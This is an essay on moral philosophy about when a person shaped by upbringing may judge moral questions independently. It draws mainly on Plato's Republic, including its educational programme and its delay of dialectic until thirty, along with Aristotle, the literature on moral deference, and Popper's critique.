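# Upbringing and Independent Moral Judgement: When May a Well-Raised Person Reason for Themselves?

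## What does it mean to rely on upbringing, and what is it to judge for oneself?

Upbringing is the shaping of a person's beliefs, feelings and habits by others, mostly before the person can assess the reasons for them. Almost everyone gets their first moral convictions this way. Parents and teachers tell a child to share and to keep promises, and praise or scold accordingly, years before the child could follow an argument for doing either. Moral philosophers and philosophers of education have long asked when a person raised this way may begin to judge moral questions for themselves, what they need first, and how much freedom to give them along the way. In the West the discussion goes back at least to Plato, and a short exchange near the start of his *Republic* (around 380 BCE) shows the problem.

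### The borrowed weapon

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates is at the house of Cephalus, a rich old merchant, and asks him whether justice is simply telling the truth and paying one's debts. He describes a man whose friend leaves weapons with him while sane, then goes mad and asks for them back. Socrates says nobody would think the man ought to return them, and Cephalus agrees. McAleer's *Fathers and Sons*, a commentary on this part of the dialogue, describes the weapon as borrowed, but the difference does not affect the argument.

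Suppose the man holding the weapon learned as a boy to return what belongs to others. Plato does not mention this, but it is a safe guess. In the notes to his 1930 translation of the *Republic*, Paul Shorey explains that returning a deposit was the typical example of just conduct throughout antiquity, because banks were rare. Thanks to this training, the man does not think of selling the weapon. He knows without working it out that his friend has a claim on him, and on any ordinary day he will do the right thing promptly, whereas he would sometimes fail to do it if he had to persuade himself to be honest each time.

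But the rule he learned covers a type of action, and such rules have exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, this objection may apply to every rule stated without terms like "wrong" or "just". Killing, for example, may not always be wrong, even if wrongful killing is. The man could amend his rule to say that he should return things unless their owners are mad. But the amended rule would give the wrong answer if a mad friend asked for his blanket, or if a sane one asked for his sword in order to murder someone.

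A better upbringing might have given the man a rule for this case, and he may well have had one, since Shorey mentions an ancient proverb about giving a knife to a child or a madman. That rule would conflict with the rule about returning property. A third rule could rank the two, but it would have exceptions of its own. Sooner or later he has to see for himself what the practice of returning property is for, and notice that arming a deranged friend does not serve that purpose.

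Socrates puts the case, which raises the question of whether Plato shares his view. Plato (about 429–347 BCE) was an Athenian of high status who wrote almost entirely in dialogues. His teacher Socrates, whom the Athenians put to death in 399 BCE, leads most of the conversations, though another speaker leads some, such as the unnamed Athenian of the *Laws*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* points out that Plato never addresses his readers in his own voice, so a speaker's view may not be Plato's own. How much caution this calls for is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* reports the usual opinion that the main character of the *Republic* in effect speaks for the author. A decent argument for that opinion is that it is hard to see why Plato would write so many works in which one speaker wins the others over if he did not want readers to take the conclusions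 seriously. It is therefore reasonable to attribute to Plato what Socrates argues at length in the *Republic*, but riskier to do so with passing remarks.

### Habit, deference and independent judgement

Much of upbringing works by habituation, which means acquiring a trait of character by repeatedly acting, and learning to feel, as someone with that trait would. The classic account is in the second book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which compares virtues with crafts. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and in the same way they become just by doing just actions. Nobody can train a stone to move upwards, even by throwing it up ten thousand times, but human beings are by nature able to acquire virtues and need practice to complete them. This practice shapes feelings as well as actions, since people who repeatedly face danger get used to feeling fear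 or confidence. Philosophers have long puzzled over how such repetition could produce someone who reasons.

Independent judgement is reaching a moral conclusion by one's own grasp of the reasons, whether or not it agrees with what one's elders taught. A woman who thinks through what her parents told her about lying and ends up agreeing with them has judged independently, although people often equate independence with rebellion. A teenager who drops the same rule because his friends have dropped it has not judged independently, since he is following his friends instead of his parents.

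The teenager is showing deference, which means accepting a moral view because someone else holds or taught it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, adds that deference depends on what sustains a belief. If someone asks for advice and comes to see the reason behind it, the adviser's word prompted the belief but no longer sustains it, so Howell does not count the case as deference. Similarly, a conviction from upbringing can begin as deference and become independent judgement without any change in its content, and an observer who looked only at behaviour might never notice.

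Many philosophers distrust deference about morality more than deference about other matters. In *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, Brick (2024) contrasts taking someone's word that it is raining, which seems as good as walking to the window, with taking someone's word that eating meat is wrong, which strikes these philosophers as a bad way to form the belief. Howell imagines a phone application that answers moral questions, and he finds something amiss in relying on it even assuming that there are moral truths and people who know them. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several explanations, including that people should try to gain and use moral understanding of their own. But some defenders of deference, Knutzen notes in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, emphasise its power to improve decisions. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* argues that deference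 is much better than trusting how things seem to oneself when understanding is out of reach or there is no time to acquire it. Howell holds that small children must defer if they are to become moral agents at all, and he does not count this as even a minor defect.

Some convictions involve neither relying on upbringing nor judging for oneself. For example, an adult may keep his promises out of habit, having forgotten who taught him to and never having asked why. He is not relying on anyone's word, but he is not reasoning either. Most people probably hold most of their convictions this way.

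Autonomy is broader than independent judgement. It means governing one's own life by judgements one can call one's own, so it covers work, marriage and religion as well as particular moral questions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* defines one version as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, to revise them where there is reason to, and to act on those one endorses. By this definition, someone can inherit all their values and still be autonomous, provided that they really assessed those values and could have rejected them.

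### Three distinctions about readiness

A person is ready to judge a given kind of matter when they may properly be left to judge it for themselves. Readiness can mean different things, and overlooking the differences causes trouble.

Thinking for oneself is different from acting on what one thinks. A fifteen-year-old may decide that her family is wrong to shun a neighbour, say so at dinner, and still not visit him while she lives at home. Howell describes deferring to his wife in action but not in belief when he wears whichever shirt she recommends without necessarily forming any belief about how it looks. The risks of thinking and acting differ too. The man with the weapon hurts no one by considering the arguments for returning it, but once he hands it over he may not be able to get it back. A parent or a government could therefore allow free discussion and restrict conduct without contradicting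 itself, and anyone who wants to restrict discussion too needs a further argument.

Being able to judge is also different from being entitled to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised in 2025) reports that the philosopher Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights over oneself. A person can easily have the rights without the capacity, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares a person who has authority over herself, but no real control, to a political leader who holds office without power. An adult who manages his money badly may still be entitled to manage it, while an eleven-year-old who sees better than her parents what a quarrel with a friend requires may still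 need their permission to go out and settle it.

So evidence about ability never settles entitlement by itself. We also need to decide how much ability is enough and who gets to assess it. For rights, the required level is usually low. According to the encyclopedia's article on autonomy, any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults, except those with debilitating conditions or under oppression, though very few people, or none, may reach autonomy as an ideal.

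Finally, readiness may refer to a stage of life or to a particular occasion. The owner of the weapon is a grown man, old enough to control his own property, but nobody should leave the decision to him on this one day. The man holding the weapon may be unready too, since if he has grown fond of it, he has a motive for finding his friend mad. Readiness also varies with the subject. The same article gives the example of addicted smokers, who govern their lives in general but cannot control their smoking. Aristotle recognised that age is only a rough guide. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that youth disqualifies a student of politics partly because the young follow their feelings, and that being young in character counts the same as being young in years. A fixed age will therefore misclassify some people generally, and nearly everyone on a bad day. It may still be worth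 having, because the alternative is for someone to judge each person's fitness each time, and that person may also be unfit to judge on the day.

### Four candidate conditions

Four conditions for being ready to judge for oneself come up repeatedly. Steady character means having feelings and habits that keep fear, anger or desire from distorting one's judgement. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that pleasure and pain can corrupt a person's judgement about what to do without affecting his judgement about geometry. Grasp of reasons means understanding why a rule holds, and so being able to tell when it does not. Experience means having met enough particular cases to recognise what sort of case one is facing, which Aristotle thought the young lack even when they are good mathematicians. Openness to correction means being willing to change one's mind when someone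 points out a mistake, as Cephalus's son Polemarchus does when Socrates shows him that people misjudge who their friends are.

In the weapon case, a shortage of any one of the four conditions could do harm. A frightened man gives the weapon back although he knows better. A man who has learned the rule but not its point returns it with a clear conscience, and one who has never seen madness mistakes it for a bad mood. A man who will not listen keeps refusing to return the weapon after his friend has recovered. Real people can also meet some of the conditions without the others. Cephalus has steady, decent habits but leaves to see to his sacrifices as soon as the argument gets going, while many clever students know the reasons but have little of the rest. Philosophers disagree about which of the four are necessary, how much of each a person needs, and whether a person has to acquire them in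 a certain order.

### Why neither extreme works

It would be simpler to have no conditions and either never question one's upbringing or question all of it and start again.

Habituation instils bad character as effectively as good. Aristotle says that we become just or unjust by acting as we do in our dealings with others, and that the habits people form from youth make "all the difference". A boy who grows up among thieves gets the same sort of training as a boy who grows up among honest traders, and his convictions may feel just as natural to him. Never questioning one's upbringing has an obvious attraction for anyone raised well, but if both boys followed that policy, the one raised among thieves would also carry on as he was taught.

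Respectable people can also teach their children moral views that are open to question. When Polemarchus takes over the argument from his father, he defends the view that justice means helping friends and harming enemies, citing the poet Simonides as his authority. Shorey calls this the formula of traditional Greek morality. Respectable people held it and taught it to their children, but Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone. Whether or not his argument succeeds, a person who never questioned what they were taught would have had no occasion to hear it.

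Questioning everything at once fails for a different reason, which is that a person needs some beliefs to reason from. Aristotle remarks that all teaching starts from what the learner already knows. Howell argues that if a person could learn from a source only after establishing that it was reliable, she would need a second source to establish that, a third to establish the reliability of the second, and so on, and she would never come to know anything. Theories of autonomy face the same kind of regress. If a desire counts as one's own only after one has reflected on it and endorsed it, the endorsement seems to need testing too, and so on.

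This argument gives only limited support to tradition. It shows that some convictions must go unexamined at any given moment, but not which ones, or that any of them should stay unexamined for good. Howell also says that the regress does not make other people's testimony a basic source of knowledge.

Socrates' approach with Cephalus is more modest than either policy. He tests the conviction that justice is returning what one owes against another that nobody present doubts, that a madman should not get his weapons back. McAleer notes that Cephalus could have kept his definition and accepted that the weapons must be returned. Logic alone does not forbid this. Most people would give up the definition because they are surer of the particular case than of the general rule.

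A weakness of this method is that the conviction used to test another probably came from the same upbringing. The encyclopedia's article on autonomy raises this worry about manipulated or oppressed people, whose reflections on their lives may be as tainted as the choices they reflect on. Beliefs from a single household can agree with one another and all be mistaken, so some of the checking has to come from people brought up differently or from seeing how things turn out.

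## What must upbringing achieve before Plato would set a child free?

Plato's plainest statement about when adults should stop governing a child comes in Book IX of the *Republic*. Socrates says that we do not leave children free until we have established something like a constitution inside them. We do this by fostering the best part of them with the best part of ourselves, until they have a guardian and ruler of their own that resembles ours.

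For Socrates, a child is ready to be set free when a ruler within the child can do what the parents have been doing, and he mentions no age. Plato therefore needs to explain what this inner ruler is, how children come to have one, and how anyone can tell when they do.

Plato bases this policy on Socrates' preceding claim that everyone is better off governed by something divine and intelligent, preferably his own but otherwise someone else's. On this view, parents may govern a small child because the child has too little reason to manage alone. They should eventually stop, because being governed by someone else is only second best for a person with enough reason of his own.

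### The man, the lion and the beast

The "best part" is reason, one of three parts of the soul that Socrates distinguishes in the fourth book. He argues from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. A thirsty man may want to drink but hold back because he has worked out that he should not. Socrates concludes that the desire and the reasoning belong to different parts of the soul, which he calls appetite and reason. Appetite is the source of desires for food, drink, sex and the money that buys them.

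The third part, spirit, is the source of anger, pride and the love of honour. It differs from appetite, because people get angry with themselves when a desire drives them against their better judgement. It also differs from reason, because children are full of spirit from birth, but most people start to reason quite late and some never do, as Glaucon, one of Socrates' main partners in the conversation, observes.

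Shortly before the remark about setting children free, Socrates illustrates all this by picturing each human being as containing a small man, a lion and a much larger, many-headed beast, with some heads tame and some wild. Anyone who thinks injustice is to our advantage in effect recommends feeding the beast and the lion and starving the man until they can drag him wherever they like. A just person puts the man in charge. The man then tends the beast as a farmer tends his land, growing the cultivated plants and checking the wild ones, and makes the lion his ally.

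A child has the inner ruler when he acts on what he judges best and his other motives mostly go along. Cleverness is not enough, since a clever child may use his wits to get more sweets than his sister. Spirit matters a great deal because it can support either his judgement or his other motives. Socrates says that someone who grows used from youth to accepting insults for the sake of money turns his lion into an ape.

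### Stories, music and the arrival of reason

The training appears in the second and third books, where Socrates and his companions design an imaginary city, Callipolis, and plan the education of its guardians, the soldiers from whom its rulers will come. McAleer points out in *Blueprints for a Platonic Utopia* that this education must at first include all the city's children. It begins with musical education, an early training through stories, poetry and music that shapes what children love and hate.

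Socrates thinks the young take on whatever pattern adults press on them, so he wants to supervise the storytellers. The stories may be fictional, but they must not mislead children about the most important things. They must portray gods as causing only good and never changing shape or deceiving. They may not show heroes wailing over the dead or losing control over food, sex or money, because a boy who hears that the children of gods behaved this way can use their example to excuse himself. Socrates also bans stories that make the underworld terrifying, since future soldiers need to believe that slavery and dishonour are worse than death.

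Socrates puts off regulating one kind of story, in which injustice makes ordinary people happy. He thinks such stories are false, but as McAleer explains, he has not yet shown that the just life is happier, so banning them now would assume what he has to prove.

The tunes matter as much as the words. Socrates removes the musical modes (roughly, keys) that suit laments and drinking parties. He keeps two, one suited to a brave man in battle and the other to someone acting moderately in peacetime. McAleer considers these rules more basic than the rules about content, because children hear music well before they can follow the words.

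The training should produce a young person who enjoys fine things and feels disgust at shameful ones "while still young" and unable to grasp the reason. Socrates says that when reason comes, someone brought up this way will welcome it because he recognises it as akin to him. This makes sense because Socrates reached the rules for the stories by argument, so the child has been learning to love what the arguments support. If a girl has always hated seeing one child cheat another, an explanation of why cheating is wrong helps her understand a feeling she already has. A boy who grew up admiring successful cheats would hear the same explanation as an attack on his heroes, and would probably look for a way to avoid accepting it.

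However, an argument's familiarity does not show that it is good. The boy would find an argument that only fools are honest just as familiar. Plato claims that good training makes a child receptive to good reasons, but training can do this only if it is already right.

Socrates then compares the aim to learning to read. We can read only when we recognise the letters in every word, large or small, and guardians must likewise recognise courage, moderation, generosity and their opposites wherever they appear. This is closer to a skill than to a set of likes and dislikes, and it would help a person facing a case that no story covered.

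Physical training accompanies the music, and Socrates says that it too is mainly for the soul. People become brutal if they only exercise and soft if they only listen to music. A man who exercises and eats well but never joins in an inquiry or discussion lets whatever love of knowledge he had grow "feeble, deaf, and blind". He becomes "a misologist and stranger to the Muses" (Shorey's translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*), a misologist being a hater of argument. He stops trying to persuade anyone and gets his way by violence.

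### Dyed wool and the tests

Good tastes are of limited use if a person loses them as soon as they become hard to keep. In the fourth book Socrates compares the guardians' education to dyeing. Dyers who want a lasting purple choose white wool, treat it carefully so that it will take the colour, and only then dip it. After that, no washing removes the colour, even with lye. If they use wool of another colour or skip the treatment, the result looks faded and ridiculous.

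The white wool stands for children with suitable natures, the treatment for music and physical training, and the dye for the city's laws, especially what they teach about what to fear. The lyes are pleasure, pain, fear and desire. Plato defines courage here as the power to preserve lawful beliefs about what is and is not to be feared. Socrates qualifies this as the courage of a citizen, and Shorey notes that Plato would rank a philosopher's courage above it. The qualification makes sense, because a person can hold a belief as firmly as wool holds dye without understanding it. A young soldier could be sure that slavery is worse than death, and die for that belief, without being able to say why.

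Plato also wants to test whether the beliefs instilled by upbringing have lasted. In the third book of the Republic, Socrates says that people give up a false belief willingly, when they learn better, but lose a true one against their will. They can lose it by theft, when they forget it or are argued out of it; by force, when pain changes their minds; or by bewitchment, when pleasure or fear does.

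The young guardians face three kinds of test from childhood on. Their elders set them tasks in which they are likely to forget their conviction that they must do what is best for the city, or be tricked out of it. The elders also put them through hard labour, pain and contests. Finally, they take them into frightening situations and then into pleasures, as trainers lead colts up to loud noises to see whether they shy. Those who pass as boys, as youths and as men become rulers, and the others who trained with them serve as their helpers.

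These tests measure conduct under pressure. A youth who can recite every reason for standing his ground fails if he runs. That seems right, since many people reason well until they are frightened. But Plato designed the tests to choose rulers. He never says that every child must pass them to be free of parental control, and he describes no test for ordinary children.

The test of persuasion is also harder to defend than the others. If a young man changes his mind after hearing an argument, his examiners have to decide whether he has lost a true belief or corrected a false one. They can tell only if they already know whether the belief was true, and Plato assumes that they do. If the examiners were wrong about what the city needed, they would fail the candidates who had noticed the mistake.

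### Does early education give reasons?

So far the training seems to shape children's feelings. Scholars disagree about whether it also gives them reasons, and the answer affects how early Plato could think a person is able to judge independently.

According to *Perceiving Virtue*, Saldana Piovanetti's (2023) doctoral thesis on ethical education in the *Republic*, the standard view is that this education trains spirit. One argument for this view is that the stories are about what is honourable and shameful, which are spirit's special concerns. The other draws on Glaucon's remark about children, since it would be odd to aim a child's education at reason when reason has hardly begun to work. A minority of scholars think the training is for reason, but even they have assumed that it works without explanations. Saldana Piovanetti goes further and argues that pupils acquire a rational account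 of the city's laws during their early education, before the age of twenty.

Part of the case comes from the text, where Socrates says that reason arrives after the child has acquired certain tastes, but does not say that it arrives after the whole course is over. He also says that forced lessons do not stay in the mind, and traces the lawlessness of people who live for honour to an education by force instead of persuasion.

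Habit also has limits, because we form habits by repetition and nobody can practise losing a parent. Saldana Piovanetti argues that a person facing such a loss has to be able to think about what to do next, and that the thinking itself eases the distress. People also hold more firmly to convictions they have reached by reasoning, because they identify with them more and would be more ashamed to abandon them.

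The standard view also faces an objection. Spirit has bad desires of its own, such as the wish to win by violence, and pupils must learn to resist them. If spirit is what learned the right values, it would have to want the violent victory and oppose that wish at the same time. It would then be two parts, by the principle Socrates used to divide the soul. This argument is ingenious but not decisive. Saldana Piovanetti allows that people can also weaken a desire indirectly, by cultivating different ones. A defender of the standard view could reply that spirit's bad desires fade in this way, or that reason resists them.

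The most awkward passage for Saldana Piovanetti is in the seventh book, where Glaucon recalls that musical education trained the guardians by habit and gave them a kind of harmony, "not knowledge", and Socrates praises his memory. Saldana Piovanetti replies that "knowledge" may mean only the grasp of the Forms there, Plato's perfect and unchanging realities, so pupils could lack it and still understand their laws. When Glaucon says that most people reason late, "late" could mean adolescence, and good schooling could bring reasoning on sooner. Pupils in Callipolis study mathematics while young.

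These replies show that an early account is possible, but not that Plato had one in mind. The argument that reasons would make people more law-abiding is better evidence of what he should have said than of what he did say. However, the standard view alone cannot explain the passage about setting children free, where adults plainly foster the child's reason. The safest conclusion is that early education works mainly through feeling, while lessons and discussion sustain and develop reason, and that Plato does not tell us when the pupil first gets an explanation.

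If the standard view is right, a well-trained twenty-year-old has reliable reactions but cannot explain them. He can do his duty, but he must complete later studies before he can judge independently. Those studies end in dialectic, which uses question and answer to test beliefs and find the reasons behind them. Most citizens never get that far. The older form of the minority view has the same consequence, since it also leaves out explanations.

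If Saldana Piovanetti is right, independence can begin in the teens and grow gradually. A pupil who has heard why the law discourages loud mourning, and agrees, can judge for herself how to behave at a funeral unlike any she has attended. She still could not define justice, but few decisions require that. This reading fits more easily with Socrates' talk of setting free a child.

### Whose ruler is it?

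On either reading, someone may object that a ruler put in a child by other people is still theirs. Suppose an empire trains a local governor in its ways, puts him in office and then withdraws its army. Few would call the country independent, even if the governor never receives another order. Socrates invites this objection when he compares upbringing to founding a constitution and says that the ruler in the child resembles the one in the adults.

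Plato's best reply is that the adults foster something the child already has, rather than supplying the ruler themselves. In the seventh book Socrates says that everyone's soul has the power to learn and needs only to turn in the right direction, so education does not put sight into blind eyes. The resemblance between the two rulers is then no more worrying than a teacher and a pupil both getting the same sum right. The pupil learned arithmetic from the teacher, but she is not obeying him when she adds, and she can catch his mistakes.

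The ninth book supports this reply by describing what the free adult does. Socrates says that this adult keeps his eyes on the constitution in his own soul and adjusts his wealth to keep it in balance. He accepts honours that he thinks will make him better, refuses those that might ruin him, and will probably stay out of politics in the city of his birth. No parent could have settled these matters in advance, and an ambitious father might disagree with his decision about politics.

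The reply is good if the adults leave the child able to reason. It is much weaker if they leave only firmly fixed beliefs, since someone who can't explain why his beliefs are true has no way to correct his teachers. That could amount to indoctrination, which means teaching beliefs in a way that makes the learner hold them regardless of reasons and evidence. Saldana Piovanetti's reading therefore gives Plato a better defence for the years before philosophy, though this doesn't prove that he held that view. Plato also expects sound reasoners to agree, so he has little reason to worry that a child's reason will resemble her parents'. Anyone who thinks sound reasoners can differ about how to live will want to know whether she ever had a real chance to disagree.

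Plato thinks some people can never be set free. Just before he turns to children, Socrates says that people look down on manual work when a man's best part is naturally too weak to control the beasts in him. Such a man should be the "slave" of the best man, who has the divine ruler within himself. Socrates insists that this is for the slave's own good, rejecting the view of Thrasymachus, his opponent in the first book, that rulers govern in their own interest. Shorey suggests in a note that the idea may be a source of Aristotle's theory of slavery.

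It is unclear how many adults this covers. *Plato's Two Republics* argues that in Books 2 to 4 people of every type can be just, whether they care most about learning, honour or money, provided that their own reason rules them. If so, an ordinary craftsman could govern himself, and only someone with unusually weak reason would need a master. Book 9 is less generous in tone, although even there Socrates complains about weak reason, not the craft itself. Callipolis promotes the gifted children of craftsmen and farmers, but Plato describes no way for a grown man under someone else's rule to show that he no longer needs it.

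## Why does Plato delay philosophical argument until the age of thirty?

A young guardian who has passed every test of steadiness may still be unable to say why his convictions are true, and Plato expects dialectic to remedy this. In the seventh book of the *Republic*, Plato's Socrates says that nobody knows what is good unless he can define it and defend his definition against every objection. Yet he wants nobody to begin practising dialectic before thirty.

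Plato does not think that older people learn better. The lawgiver Solon boasted of learning many things as he grew old, but Socrates replies that an old man is even worse at learning than at running. Socrates thinks heavy work belongs to the young, and he assigns them a lot of it.

### The timetable

| Age | What the pupils do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Learn arithmetic, geometry and related subjects through play; watch battles on horseback | Natural ability and nerve |
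| Two or three years before 20 | Train physically, with no study | Conduct during hard exercise |
| 20 to 30 | A chosen group connects the subjects it learned separately as children | Whether they can see how things fit together |
| 30 to 35 | A smaller group studies only dialectic | Whether they can reason without relying on the senses |
| 35 to 50 | Hold military commands and other offices | Whether they stay steady when others try to sway them |
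| From 50 | Those who have passed everything come to see the good itself, then study philosophy and take turns ruling | Nothing further |

Play suits the early lessons partly because it shows adults what each child is good at. Study stops during physical training because tired, sleepy people do not learn. Socrates calls the work that begins at twenty the chief test of talent for dialectic, since a dialectician is someone who sees how things are connected. The years in office give future rulers practical experience they would otherwise lack. All this applies to women with the right abilities as well as to men.

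The numbers are approximate. When Socrates says that dialectic should take twice as long as physical training, Glaucon asks whether he means six years or four, and Socrates tells him to make it five.

### The adopted son and the puppies

Socrates says that dialectic needs great care because the people who practise it in his day are "infected with lawlessness". He thinks they deserve some sympathy and tells a story to explain why.

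A boy grows up in a large, rich family, surrounded by flatterers. When he reaches manhood, he discovers that the couple who raised him are not his parents, and he cannot find his real ones. Before the discovery, he honoured the couple more than the flatterers and was more likely to obey them in important matters. Afterwards, unless he has an unusually good nature, he stops caring about them and lives as the flatterers suggest.

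The couple stand for the convictions about justice and honour that a person grows up with, and the flatterers stand for pleasures that always tempt him but that decent people resist. The discovery that the couple are not his real parents stands for the refutation of those convictions. Someone asks the young man what is honourable, and he gives the answer he learned from the lawgiver. The questioner refutes him repeatedly, in different ways, until he thinks that what he called honourable is no more honourable than shameful. The same happens with justice and goodness. The real parents stand for the true principles, and since he cannot find them, he turns to whatever way of life flatters his desires.

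Suppose a young man says, like Cephalus, that justice is returning what one owes, and a questioner asks whether he should return weapons to a friend who has gone mad. He ought to conclude that his definition was too simple. If he concludes instead that returning things is no more just than keeping them, he has reasoned badly, because the example only works if he is still sure that nobody should arm a madman. Heckel (2023), in *Plato on Correcting Philosophical Corruption*, links this kind of mistake to Plato's *Phaedo*, where people come to hate argument because they lack the skill to tell good arguments from bad.

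The young man could also have kept honouring the couple while he looked for his parents, and Heckel thinks Plato prefers this. In practice, he would keep returning what he borrows while he tries to work out why he should.

The comparison has a weakness, because most of us would say the son owes the couple a great deal for bringing him up, whoever his parents are. Inherited convictions may likewise deserve some respect even if they are not quite true, for example because they let people trust one another.

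Socrates then describes boys who do the refuting themselves. When they first taste argument they treat it as a sport, copying the people who refuted them, and like puppies they enjoy tearing at anyone who comes near. After winning and losing many of these contests they disbelieve everything they used to believe, and they give philosophy a bad name. An older man would rather imitate someone who is looking for the truth. The trouble is partly the boys' motive, since a boy who argues only to win has no use for a true answer once he has won. In *Undergraduate Philosophy and the Corruption of the Youth*, Rogers likens dialectic to a search and this sort of quarrelling to a fight.

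### Three assumptions

In delaying philosophical argument, Plato assumes that refuting a belief is easier than finding a better one, that people's beliefs keep their desires in check, and that argument is less dangerous for people of the right age and temperament.

Refutation is clearly easier and much faster than the constructive side of dialectic. One counterexample is enough to refute a general definition, and a bright boy can think of one in an afternoon. Rogers, drawing on the scholar Richard Robinson, describes the constructive side as a process in which the dialectician adopts a hypothesis, tries to derive a contradiction from it, revises it if he finds one, and continues for months or years until a hypothesis survives every attempt.

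But this creates a problem for Plato, because a student who starts dialectic at thirty will not see the good until he is fifty. He too may spend years without the truth after losing his old definitions. Starting late does not obviously shorten this period, though he is older when he goes through it. Socrates says in the sixth book that he cannot define the good, yet he has not gone over to the flatterers. Lacking the truth is evidently not enough to corrupt someone, so the argument depends heavily on the other two assumptions.

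Heckel's account of the soul explains why belief might restrain desire. In the eighth book of the *Republic*, Socrates describes a young man who models himself on his honour-loving father until a court ruins the father. The son then throws the love of honour off "the throne in his own soul" and takes up money-making, and greed comes to rule him instead. Heckel argues that refutation can have the same effect, because it discredits both the belief and the part of the soul that was in charge, so control passes to whichever part takes it first.

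Plato's own account of early education counts against this delay. Children learn to feel disgust at what is shameful before they can define the honourable, so refuting their definition need not remove the disgust. A student who cannot explain why theft is wrong will probably still not steal. If good training is as lasting as the dye to which Socrates compares it, guardians should be able to lose an argument about morality without losing their good character.

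Socrates tells Glaucon to take precautions even with his own thirty-year-olds, so it would be a weaker answer to say that he is describing Athenians without this training. A better answer is that feelings may weaken once a person stops thinking them justified. A man who decides that his dislike of cheating is merely a product of his upbringing has one less reason to resist when cheating would benefit him. This probably happens to some people over time, but Plato gives no reason to think it happens to most. Rogers says he has seen the effects of refutation within a single first-year philosophy course, but that is a teacher's impression, and a student who doubts everything in a seminar may still live much as before.

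Age and temperament are separate safeguards, though Socrates doesn't distinguish them. He says that only people with orderly and stable natures should take part in dialectic. In *Good Character and Philosophy in Plato's Republic*, MacNeill (2020) argues that in the dialogue, good character is necessary but not sufficient for success in philosophy. This fits Socrates' remark that when a clever person serves vice (Plato's word covers bad character generally), he does more harm the sharper his mind is. But if temperament protects people, a steady man of twenty should be safer than an unsteady one of forty, so why must the steady one wait until thirty?

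One reason is that his elders need time to find out whether he is steady, and another is that he needs practice. In an earlier paper, Heckel points out that the seventh book treats contradiction as educational in one place and corrupting in another. The educational kind arises when a finger looks large beside one neighbour and small beside another, which makes us ask what largeness is. Nobody's way of life depends on the answer, so puzzles like this seem a safe way to learn that an apparent contradiction may have a solution.

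Shorey takes a similar view in his notes, saying that Plato would not have students debate the Ten Commandments before they could spell and recognise a logical fallacy. On this reading, thirty is a rough estimate of when selected people will have the necessary skill and steadiness. Plato may well be right that the craze for winning arguments fades with age, but many people over thirty still have it.

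### Socrates and the young men of Athens

Plato has Socrates give this warning, though Socrates spent much of his life arguing with the young. In the *Apology*, Plato's version of Socrates' defence at his trial, Socrates says that rich young men with free time choose to follow him. They enjoy hearing him examine people, and they go off and examine others in the same way. The people they examine then get angry with Socrates and say that he corrupts the young. These young men closely resemble the puppies, which might suggest that Plato had come to agree with the accusers.

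The historian George Grote was among those who thought that Plato changed his mind about such discussions after writing his early dialogues. Shorey disagrees, noting that the *Sophist*, which he dates after the *Republic*, is more favorable to argument with the young. He also notes that Plato often shows Socrates talking to boys in a simpler and more improving style.

LibreTexts' *Abuses of Refutation* offers another defence, that Socrates is attacking the sophists, who were paid to teach people to argue persuasively whether or not they were right. This explains the puppies fairly well, but not the adopted son. He is undone by the question "What is the honourable?" Socrates asks questions of just this sort, and a sincere questioner could do the same harm. The passage doesn't exempt inherited beliefs from questioning, either. Heckel observes that the older man faces questions about the same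 lawful beliefs as the younger one, and that the two differ in what they do afterwards.

Rogers finds three justifications in Plato for refuting people: it makes them want to know, rids them of the conceit that they already know, and shames them into caring about their souls. All three apply at twenty as much as at thirty, so Socrates had good reasons to question the young, though the *Republic* gives a good reason to worry about the results. Plato can consistently believe that refutation harms some young people and that Athens was wrong to execute Socrates. But he cannot easily accept the defence Socrates also makes at his trial, that he was never anyone's teacher and is not responsible for how his listeners turn out, because the adopted son's questioners could have said the same.

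### Popper's charge

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) says that Plato delays philosophical argument because he is "afraid of the power of thought" and wants to prevent political change. On Popper's account, members of the upper class fight while they are young and, once they are too old to think independently, become dogmatic students who pass on the city's doctrine.

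In the sixth book, Socrates has people take up harder mental exercise as their minds mature, and lets them devote themselves entirely to philosophy once they are too old for public and military duties. Popper relies on this passage, but he translates it as admitting people to the highest studies only at that later age. He concedes that the seventh book allows dialectic from thirty, though he stresses that the vision of the good must wait until fifty. People are not too old to think at thirty, and students who must answer every objection to their views do not sound dogmatic.

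Popper also draws support from Plato's *Parmenides*, in which the old philosopher Parmenides gets a young Socrates into difficulties. Popper takes this to show that even Socrates was once too young for dialectic. However, Crisis Magazine's *What Plato Advises* quotes Parmenides telling Socrates, who is probably about twenty, to practise argument hard "while you are still young". This advice fits neither Popper's reading nor the *Republic*'s age limit.

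Popper's argument about selection is stronger. He says that people in authority choose those who obey and believe them, and mistake a quick grasp of their intentions for initiative. The guardians' test of persuasion already carried this risk, and the late start makes it worse. The elders select at twenty and again at thirty, partly for steadiness in what the law requires, so a man they reject for raising a sound objection never reaches the stage where he could argue his case. Plato could reply that the elders have studied dialectic themselves and will recognise a good objection, but this answers the worry only if their studies led them to the truth.

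Klosko's *Popper's Plato* confirms the general opinion that Popper's book did much to change how people see Plato's politics, despite significant problems with many of its claims and its evidence. Both points apply to the question of why Plato delays philosophical argument until the age of thirty.

### Young people in other cities

Plato worried that immature people could use the tools of philosophy for sophistry, and he designed the delay for a city that raises its children well. Pruss (2025), in *Plato and teaching philosophy to the young*, uses hypothetical figures to show why the quality of the upbringing matters. He supposes that an intelligent young person in our society has a 50% chance of going astray without philosophical training and a 35% chance with it, so the training does more good than harm. If only 10% went astray without philosophy in a better society, the same training would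 do more harm than good.

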